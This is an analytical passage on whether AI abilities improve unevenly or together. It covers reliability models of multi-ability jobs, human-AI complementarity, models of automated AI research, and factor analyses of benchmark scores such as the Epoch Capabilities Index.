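Multiplying the five reliabilities assumes that the abilities fail independently. In practice some attempts are harder in every way, so failures may coincide. If they coincide as much as possible, the job succeeds as often as its weakest ability does. The job in case A would then reach an even chance of success in year 3, almost a year earlier than if failures were independent. In case B it would get there only about six weeks earlier, because memory already causes most of the failures.

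Based on tests of AI agents on long tasks, Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. We would expect this if long tasks consisted of many steps that all had to succeed.

Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length T is e^(−(T/λ)^k). λ sets how long the agent typically lasts, and k is 1 if the risk of failure per minute is constant and below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. He found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as one they complete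 half the time, AI agents would succeed 6% of the time and people 20%, compared with 0.1% if the risk were constant.

Agents may recover from some mistakes, or the data may mix easy tasks with hard ones. A mixture would also make the risk appear to fall, since agents that get far into a task are mostly working on the easy ones. Either way, simple multiplication probably makes long jobs look too hard.

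Ordinary office work looks even less like a chain of independent steps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI-written text for tasks from their occupations. The models produced work that was usable without edits 60% of the time, and this rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. If the longer tasks were chains of ten independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the models would complete them only 0.6% of the time.

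Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress is a "rising tide" that lifts success on short and long tasks alike, rather than a series of "crashing waves" that suddenly make particular tasks possible. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to just over 70% in 15 months. A logistic curve with that slope would take about 12 years to climb from 10% to 90%, compared with 2.2 years for each ability in the five-ability model.

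But these are averages over thousands of tasks, so they could hide jumps in individual tasks, as in case B. Task length would also predict success poorly if each task depended on a different missing ability. The tasks were easier than real jobs in that each prompt contained all the necessary information and the models had to answer in 700 words or less. On METR's software and research tasks, success fell about four times as steeply with length. The five-ability model is a better fit for such work, where an agent must act for a long time and an early mistake can spoil the result.

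### Abilities that replace one another, and help from people

Some jobs can be done in several ways. If any one of the five abilities were enough, the strongest would matter most instead of the weakest. Case B would reach a 50% chance of success just before year 1 and case A just after year 2, so unevenness would bring that point forward by more than a year. *On Jaggedness* gives the example of scientific work that is easy to check, since one correct proof settles a problem however many attempts failed.

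Most jobs lie somewhere between needing every ability and needing only one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) covers part of this range with a family of averages. The ordinary average lets strengths fully offset weaknesses, while increasingly strict averages penalise weaknesses more. GPT-5 (2025), which scored zero for storing long-term memories, scored 58% on the ordinary average of ten abilities but 24% when Fourati combined the ordinary and stricter averages.

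Raising that zero to 30% would add 3 points to the ordinary average, but Fourati found a much larger gain on the combined measure. A single zero would make the stricter averages zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, and the size of the gain depends partly on that arbitrary choice. The calculation illustrates how much a bottleneck could matter, but measuring its actual effect requires observing real jobs.

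Human help is more useful when abilities are uneven. If a person takes over the memory part of the job in case B, the AI reaches an even chance of success on the rest a year earlier. In case A, taking over any one part saves only about six weeks, because the AI is no more reliable at the other four. This supports AI Impacts' objection that people can use AI's strengths before it can do the whole job.

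That objection works less well for speed. Say the job takes a person ten hours, two for each of its five parts, and AI takes a minute for each part it can do. With a person doing the memory work, the job takes 2 hours and 4 minutes. When AI can do that part too, the job takes 5 minutes, which is about 25 times faster. Human help made the earlier progress smoother but left a large jump in speed for the end. AI Impacts concedes a version of this, noting that a human driver can't use the speed of a computer that can't drive safely.

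Companies may also adopt AI in jumps even when its abilities improve smoothly. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of the result depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, as reliabilities are here. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much a company gains from automating the next, and it may be more profitable to automate several together or none than to automate just one.

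The effect of improving a weak step also depends on where it falls in the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out neighbouring steps without a person in between. If AI is weak at the last of five steps, it can still do the first four in a row, but if it is weak at the middle one, a person has to take over halfway and then hand the work back. Improving the middle step joins two short runs into one long one, so a small gain in quality can save much more work than usual.

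### Abilities that speed up the others

An ability that helps developers improve AI can make every later jump faster. Suppose that in case B, reliable programming doubles the speed of all progress from year 3 onwards. The chance of success at the job then reaches 50% in about year 4.1 instead of 5.1, and rises from 10% to 90% in one year instead of 1.9. If the speed-up requires all five abilities, it cannot begin until memory works. Uneven abilities therefore make the speed-up start earlier if one strong ability is enough to trigger it, and later if all of them are needed.

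AI research probably lies between these extremes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models it as many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which need people. Progress can speed up if AI does a larger share of the tasks, or if it gets more work out of the same computer chips on the tasks it already does. With a fixed number of researchers and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits how fast research can go.

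People limit output in this model much less than a missing ability does in the five-ability job, because they can spend all their time on the tasks AI cannot do. If AI does a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, research can reach at most (1 − α)^(−2.56) times the output of people alone. This limit is about 6 times when AI does half the tasks and 370 times when it does 90%. The exponent depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another, which Tadepalli takes from earlier estimates.

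For each of the two ways, Tadepalli estimates how many times its contribution doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both numbers are above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both are very uncertain, and progress explodes in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency, or how much work each chip does, would then be more likely to limit progress, even if AI learned to do new tasks quickly. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists that as a possible limit, along with a shortage of training data and long training runs.

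Economists reach similar results for the economy as a whole. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until AI removes the vast majority of weak links. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, growth becomes unlimited within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields. The findings are compatible because weak links could delay a large acceleration without preventing it.

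### Combining uneven systems

AI systems with different weaknesses can compensate for each other. For example, one system might be reliable at programming, planning and checking, and another at checking, image reading and memory. If each job requires one or more of these five abilities, there are 31 possible jobs. The two systems can do 13 of them separately and all 31 together, though neither has improved. A company that connected them could therefore produce a jump that tests of either system would not predict.

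The mathematician Terence Tao made a more general version of this point in a post about pictures that show AI's abilities as a spiky shape growing over a round shape that represents human abilities. He thinks these pictures are too simple, because there are a huge number of mental tasks and people's abilities are spiky too. With so many dimensions, combining several narrow sets of abilities can make far more tasks possible than expanding one of them. People and AI tools can therefore do much more together than separately, especially if their strengths differ.

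*On Jaggedness* gives a formula for the best case of a person and an AI working together. Whichever is better at a task does it, and the quality of the whole job is the product of the task scores. If the AI scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tasks and the person scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the AI alone achieves 0.16, the person alone 0.23, and the two together 0.73. This requires that the tasks can be separated and that someone, or the AI itself, knows whether the person or the AI is better at each one. The gains shrink when every part of a job mixes things AI does well with things it does badly.

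Handing work over can introduce errors too. If a job needs four handovers and each succeeds 95% of the time, about a fifth of jobs fail even when everyone does their own part perfectly. A combination can also lack something essential. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao expects AI and proof-checking software to let mathematicians specialise. But he warns that AI which proposes strategies without checking them would produce a flood of untested ideas. In his post, Tao adds that the wrong combination may achieve the stated goal but cause several unwanted side effects.

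## Studies that find one general factor in benchmark scores

The five-ability model left open whether the abilities of real AI systems arrive together or years apart. Benchmark scores are the largest body of evidence on this, because developers and evaluators have tested hundreds of models on hundreds of benchmarks. Researchers who analyse these scores usually find that one number per model, or at most two or three, accounts for most of the differences between models. That doesn't settle the question by itself, because in both versions of the five-ability job every ability improves every year, so models released a year apart would rank identically on all five.

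### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Chess puzzles can have ratings on the same scale as chess players, so that a player has an even chance of solving a puzzle with the same rating. The ECI treats AI models and benchmarks in much the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles item response theory, a statistical approach that educational testers developed to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. A logistic curve links them:

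score(m, b) = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Epoch AI assigns GPT-5 an ECI of 150. For a model with that ECI, the slope times the gap between ECI and difficulty on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72%. The same calculation gives 59% on WeirdML. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but only within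 a narrow range, since models far above or below its difficulty all score close to 100% or 0%.

Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Epoch AI works backwards from real scores to find the values that fit them best. Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. With the difficulties and slopes above, the WeirdML score implies an ECI of about 150 and the ARC-AGI score implies about 140. No single capability value fits both, so the estimate falls somewhere in between and the formula gets both scores slightly wrong. If models have separate abilities, the evidence for them will be in these errors.

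Two models can have ECI scores even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. An old model may have been tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, but models released in between were tested on some of both, and their scores show how much harder the hard benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues call this "stitching". They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

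The formula depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the values of two models by hand to set the scale. The formula makes no assumption about release dates or computing power, so any steady rise in the index over time comes from the benchmark scores.

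Epoch AI also adjusts the scores for guessing and faulty questions before using them. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so Epoch AI counts 25% as zero and 62.5% as 50%. An early version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its easier tiers, and Epoch AI rescales those scores to count the highest achievable score as full marks.

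### How well one number predicts scores

The formula assumes that each model has a single capability, so the evidence for that assumption is how closely the formula's predictions match real scores, not the existence of the index. Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Part of this match is automatic, because the capabilities were calculated to fit those same scores.

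Predicting data that was not used in the fit is a harder test. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons, which the index did not then include. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of METR's models, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough models in common with METR's data. Six benchmarks beat the index, but each had at most 13 models to compare.

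A number that summarises scores in mathematics, general knowledge, reading and other fields predicts how long a software task a model can complete, usually better than any one test does. This is fairly strong evidence that the benchmarks have something in common. But "general" capability here means capability across the tests that people have chosen to build and run, so this is weaker evidence about tasks that no benchmark resembles. Ho and colleagues caution that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that dividing one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence on the index.

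Some of the index's errors were also consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Random noise would not favour one company's models on one kind of task. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images.

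### Correlations between benchmarks

Rank correlations offer a check on the index because they don't depend on any assumed curve. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports an overall median rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks. (A longer write-up of the same analysis gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It compared ranks rather than raw scores because scores bunch together near 0% and 100%, which distorts ordinary correlations.

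The fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, and each pair had at least five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Any single correlation could therefore be badly wrong, but chance would not produce a median of 0.73 across all the pairs.

The median within fields (0.79) is only slightly higher than the median across them (0.68), so a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test does. If the two abilities were unrelated, rank in one would not predict rank in the other. However, a wide spread of release dates raises both medians.

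Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, which is high partly because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so the index is a poor guide to which models do best on at least one benchmark.

### A general component and "Claudiness"

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the ECI to look for what remains after removing general capability. The analysis included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had scores for several reasoning settings, Burnham used the highest. Many scores were still missing, so Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

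The largest component explained about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The component is therefore close to a plain average of all the tests, and a model can score highly on it only by doing well on nearly all of them.

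Even random numbers produce some components by chance, so Burnham compared the real components with those from random tables of the same size. The general component was much larger than chance would explain, the next largest was borderline, and the rest were small enough to be noise.

The borderline component gave positive weights to simulated office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. It gave negative weights to understanding video, predicting simple physics from pictures and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Burnham first read it as being good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions by itself, but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as Claude's, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4,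 and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

GPT-5 was one of the most capable models but had the lowest Claudiness. This is possible because the components are uncorrelated with each other by construction. The general component shows how high a model's scores are overall, and Claudiness shows where they are higher or lower than expected from that level.

Filling in missing scores from similar models probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than it is. If a model is unusually weak at vision but has not been tested on it, the analysis gives it a vision score close to those of similar models, which hides the weakness. The estimate that the general component explains half of the variation may therefore be too high, though noise in individual benchmarks lowers the estimate.

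Newer results suggest that Claudiness was more than a statistical accident. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version of the index that keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but estimates a model's capability only from its scores in one field. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, have done better in software than their general ECI implies. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a mathematics ECI within one point of their general ECI. Epoch AI scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so these figures can't show whether AI is improving faster at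 software or at mathematics.

### Factor analysis

Psychologists usually study human intelligence with factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis. A principal component is chosen to account for as much of the variation in the scores as possible, including each test's own noise, while a factor accounts only for variation that the tests share. Each test has a "loading", which in a one-factor model is its correlation with the factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of that test's variation that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

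In an early study from 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on tests from HELM, a collection of benchmarks, and found three factors rather than one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. With only 29 models, it is hard to tell whether the tests measure three related abilities or one ability in slightly different ways.

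In 2024, Ilić and Gignac published a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, which left 591. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, and one general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. They also found one smaller factor, for knowledge and reading, though they had expected four narrower ones. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation.

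This doesn't mean that AI models have more general intelligence than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes their scores more reliable and raises the correlations. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good human intelligence test. None covered spatial ability, and three sets of knowledge questions were almost the same test, correlating with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from a single elementary mathematics test, so a test's subject evidently doesn't reliably predict which other tests it will correlate with.

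Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. Similarly, a pupil may do well in every school subject because they are good at solving new problems or because they have studied every subject thoroughly, and their grades alone aren't enough to tell which.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated this analysis with newer models and harder tests. They took 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Like Burnham, they compared the results with random data, and the comparison pointed to a single factor. That factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

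The size of the general factor depends heavily on which tests researchers choose, so the figures of about 50%, 66% and 75% do not show it growing stronger over time. Burnham's tests included video, computer use and games, and Burnham's components had to account for noise as well as shared variation. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten standard benchmarks that all aim to measure general ability, and they regard the high figure partly as a sign that such benchmarks are redundant.

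### Tests from neuropsychology

Haznitrama and colleagues therefore built a different kind of test, adapting three that psychologists give to people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid. In a spatial working memory task, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker must discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes without warning. The researchers gave text and picture versions to ten AI models and compared the results with those of small groups of people.

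The combined score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, so general capability seems to extend to simple puzzles that don't look much like those benchmarks. But with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

Some of the separate tests gave different results. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns. The second correlation is tentative because it is based on only six models. If it holds up, the ability to reason about pictures is partly separate from other abilities. The factor analysis could not have shown this because its ten benchmarks hardly measured reasoning about pictures.

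The box task shows that a high general score can coexist with an odd weakness. The models didn't have to remember their earlier moves because they could see a full record of them. People without such a record still scored 0.88 on the hard picture version, where several models scored close to zero. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no new information about the boxes. The models' scores also varied widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three runs.

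People mostly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, while the models had that information in front of them and had trouble using it. Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same versions of the tests were difficult for models and people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as well as people matched each other. For the other eight models, agreement with people was near zero or negative, where negative agreement means that a model tended to do relatively well where people did badly.

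### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If a few numbers determine a model's scores, we should be able to predict its results on benchmarks it hasn't been tested on. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), using 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks. They had scores for 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and roughly half of those scores came from sources other than the model's developer. Where a model or benchmark had several versions, they kept only one, because near-copies would have made prediction too easy.

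The researchers hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Their method describes each model with a few numbers and each benchmark with matching weights, and it worked best with two numbers per model. In the part of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variation. The median error on the hidden scores was 4.6 percentage points. This is about as accurate as one could hope for, because rerunning the same test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different software can change it by more than 5.

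Five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other results with a median error of 3.9 points. The five cover difficult science questions, expert-level questions in many subjects, competitive programming, general knowledge and abstract puzzles. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested whether the pattern holds for models released later. For each of 27 models, they used only data from before its release plus five of its own scores, and the median error was 4.8 points.

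These predictions would have failed if the relationships between abilities had changed suddenly, but new models in the period studied mostly followed the pattern of earlier ones. However, the median error does not show how large the worst errors were, and a model with one unexpected and dangerous skill could fit the pattern almost everywhere else. Zeng and Papailiopoulos advise against dropping benchmarks merely because their scores are predictable, since running them can reveal where a model fails.

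The best predictions needed two numbers rather than one, which fits Burnham's finding that something small but real remains after general capability.

### One ability, many investments or shared resources

These methods cannot distinguish the "deep" world, where models have one underlying ability, from the "contingent" world, where they have many that developers improve separately. Burnham, who proposed the two worlds, considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent one. Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at it but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. That would be hard to explain if there were only one ability to improve. The gap in mathematics has recently narrowed, which fits either world, because Anthropic may have invested more in mathematics or its progress elsewhere may have carried over.

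Burnham thinks developers' spending is better evidence. Developers pay heavily for specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces where a model can practise the tasks of a particular industry. This spending would be strange if improving one ability improved all the others. The evidence isn't conclusive, because practice in one industry might also help in the rest, and a company could want both benefits.

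Ho and colleagues found mild evidence the other way. They compared nine benchmarks that at least one leading AI company had publicly reported with ten that none had, all from 2024 or later. The unreported group included tests of creative writing, computer-aided design and the game Factorio. If companies had to train for each benchmark separately, their models should do much worse on the ones they never advertise. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

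This makes it unlikely that high scores come mainly from training for particular benchmarks. It is weaker evidence against the contingent world as a whole, because companies may pay for training in broad fields rather than for individual tests. They may train on creative writing, for example, because customers want it, whether or not they report a score for it.

The choice of models also favours a general factor. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to enter the ECI, and Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own fields. A program that only plays Go would not appear. Because the studies mostly compare products that companies designed to do everything, they show that these products are broadly good or bad, but can't show that every AI system has to be.

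A third explanation is that abilities are separate but depend on the same resources. Rain helps both wheat and beans grow, even though neither crop helps the other. Computing power may be a shared resource of this kind. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational scaling laws", which use public scores from many models instead of expensive training experiments. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of this work, a handful of components explain much of the variation in scores, and within some families of models, each component rises by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in training computation.

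Similarly, Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tended to score higher on the general factor. The number of adjustable values in a model's network correlated at 0.54 with its score on the general factor, and the gains with size were largest among small models. This link is substantial, but size is far from a complete explanation, since models of the same size still differed a lot.

If abilities depend on shared resources, the breadth of a jump would depend on which resource improved, a possibility that neither of Burnham's worlds captures. A much larger training run could raise many abilities at once, even if they had nothing else in common, while better practice problems for one industry would raise only the abilities that industry uses. In the deep world, either change could raise every ability, provided that it improved the underlying one.

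## Evidence for further dimensions and the limits of correlation

Separate abilities can rise together over time as well as with computing power. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so scores from several years of releases will correlate even if the underlying abilities are unrelated. Studies that account for this still find a large general factor, but they also find signs of smaller dimensions.

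### How release dates create correlation

Suppose developers release a new group of models every year for six years. Within each group, coding ability and translation ability each have a standard deviation of 1. The two are unrelated, so a model that codes better than others of its year is no more likely to translate well. But the average of each skill rises by 1 every year.

Across all six groups combined, the yearly averages run from 0 to 5 and have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.92. Differences between models of the same year add 1, which gives each skill a total variance of 3.92. The skills share only the yearly rise, so their correlation is 2.92/3.92, or about 0.74. That is close to the median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between real benchmarks.

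The correlation depends on how many years the data cover. For the same two skills, it would be 0.2 over two years, 0.4 over three and 0.92 over twelve. Principal component analysis doesn't solve the problem. Five unrelated skills that rose in this way for six years would still produce a first component that has equal positive weights and accounts for about 80% of the variation.

Real benchmarks cover very different periods. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons include models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores can more easily diverge from those on other benchmarks.

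### What models of the same period can show

One remedy is to compare only models released at about the same time. Another is to fit a trend line through each benchmark's scores over time and compare only how far each model's score is above or below that line. In the invented example, either method would correctly reduce the correlation to about zero. If real benchmarks still correlate strongly after such an adjustment, release dates cannot be the whole explanation.

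A weak correlation after the adjustment is harder to interpret. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, and each adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the ability has a standard deviation of 2 across all models, the tests correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.5 among one year's models, they correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. The tests still measure a single ability, but that year's models differ so little in it that noise causes most of the variation in their scores.

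Adjusting for dates also removes real progress. If AI had one underlying ability that improved steadily, most of its effect on scores would look like a trend over time, and the adjustment would subtract it.

### What remains after the adjustment

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gathered published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science). The first component explained 90% of the variation in these scores.

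Release dates explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. If dates were the only link between two benchmarks, the correlation between them could be at most 0.72. A first component that explains 90% of the variation across five benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the benchmarks must share something besides release dates. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variation.

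Krakauer also looked at shorter periods and found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. In the earlier period, companies mostly trained larger models on more data, while later they tried different designs and trained some models specifically for code or long chains of reasoning. This is plausible, but with seven models in each period, one or two unusual models could produce much of the difference. For later models, the first component explained 64% of the variation on four benchmarks instead of five, but only four models had complete scores.

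One pair of benchmarks, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), had a correlation of only 0.04, which might suggest that programming and difficult general knowledge are separate abilities. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Early models also had no MMLU-Pro scores, so the comparison covers a narrower range of ability than most of the others.

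After removing the first component, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, removing the component creates negative correlations by itself. The first component is almost a plain average of the five benchmarks, so removing it leaves the differences between each model's scores and that model's own average. These five differences must sum to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

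The individual pairs are more informative than the average. The remaining variation in MATH scores correlated positively with that in GPQA Diamond scores, and the same was true of GSM8K and HumanEval. These two pairs also had the strongest correlations after the date adjustment, at 0.86 and 0.90, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had the weakest, at 0.47. Hard reasoning may therefore differ somewhat from carrying out routine steps correctly, though both improve with general capability.

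### Why two tests of the same data disagree

More recent models give similar results. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. (One model run at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations.) The first component explained 79.4% of the variation in their scores.

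Zhu also extracted three factors. Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on the largest factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of this effect is very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. When Zhu counted each model only once, the share fell by 24 points instead of 15.

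Four of the twelve benchmarks simulate paid work, such as preparing professional documents or handling a bank's customers. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four measure something that a general score misses, with hypotheses fixed in advance.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the benchmarks had more than one factor, and whether the four work benchmarks formed their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random data would usually produce. The second component explained 7.6% of the variation, but it needed about 13% to pass, so by this test there was only one factor.

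In the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on each work benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Three factors also gave better predictions for seven of the eight non-work benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to paid work. The advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall.

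Zhu attributes the disagreement to the two tests' different standards. A small second dimension can improve predictions slightly without being large enough to stand out from random data. The structural test is also especially strict when the first component is large. In Zhu's data, the other eleven components together accounted for only 20.6% of the variation, so the second would have needed almost two thirds of that to pass.

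Krakauer used the same kind of test and never found a significant second component. On the main set of five benchmarks, a second component had to explain about 30% of the variation to pass, but only 10% remained after the first, so even a real second dimension would have failed. The predictive result is therefore better evidence on this question, and it agrees with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's finding that two numbers per model predict missing scores better than one.

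### Model size as a hidden cause

Larger models also tend to be better at many things, so size could produce a general factor even among models released together. An Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. The thesis used 19 kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them.

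The average rank correlation between the tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after subtracting the score predicted from each model's size, so size leaves much of the correlation unexplained. Comparison with random data supported five factors before this adjustment and six after it. Random data produce much weaker patterns when there are thousands of models, so an analyst can detect smaller factors than Zhu could with 96 configurations.

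In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor still accounted for 72% of the shared variation. The thesis argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. Its preferred analysis treats size as a cause of ability and assumes that scores follow S-shaped curves. In that analysis, the large factor splits into three main ones, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The largest covers tasks such as counting objects and reading simple tables, the next covers sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the smallest covers keeping track of many changes. These abilities start to improve at different model sizes, and the ability to track changes appears mostly in the largest models. This resembles case B in the five-ability model, where abilities arrive one after another.

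However, an analysis with the S-shaped curves but without size divided the large factor in almost the same way, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so including size did not cause the split. The result is therefore better evidence about how analysts should treat scores near 0% and 100% than about whether size creates the general factor. A general ability could be real even if it were linked to size, just as fitness is more than a stand-in for hours of training even though people who train more tend to be fitter.

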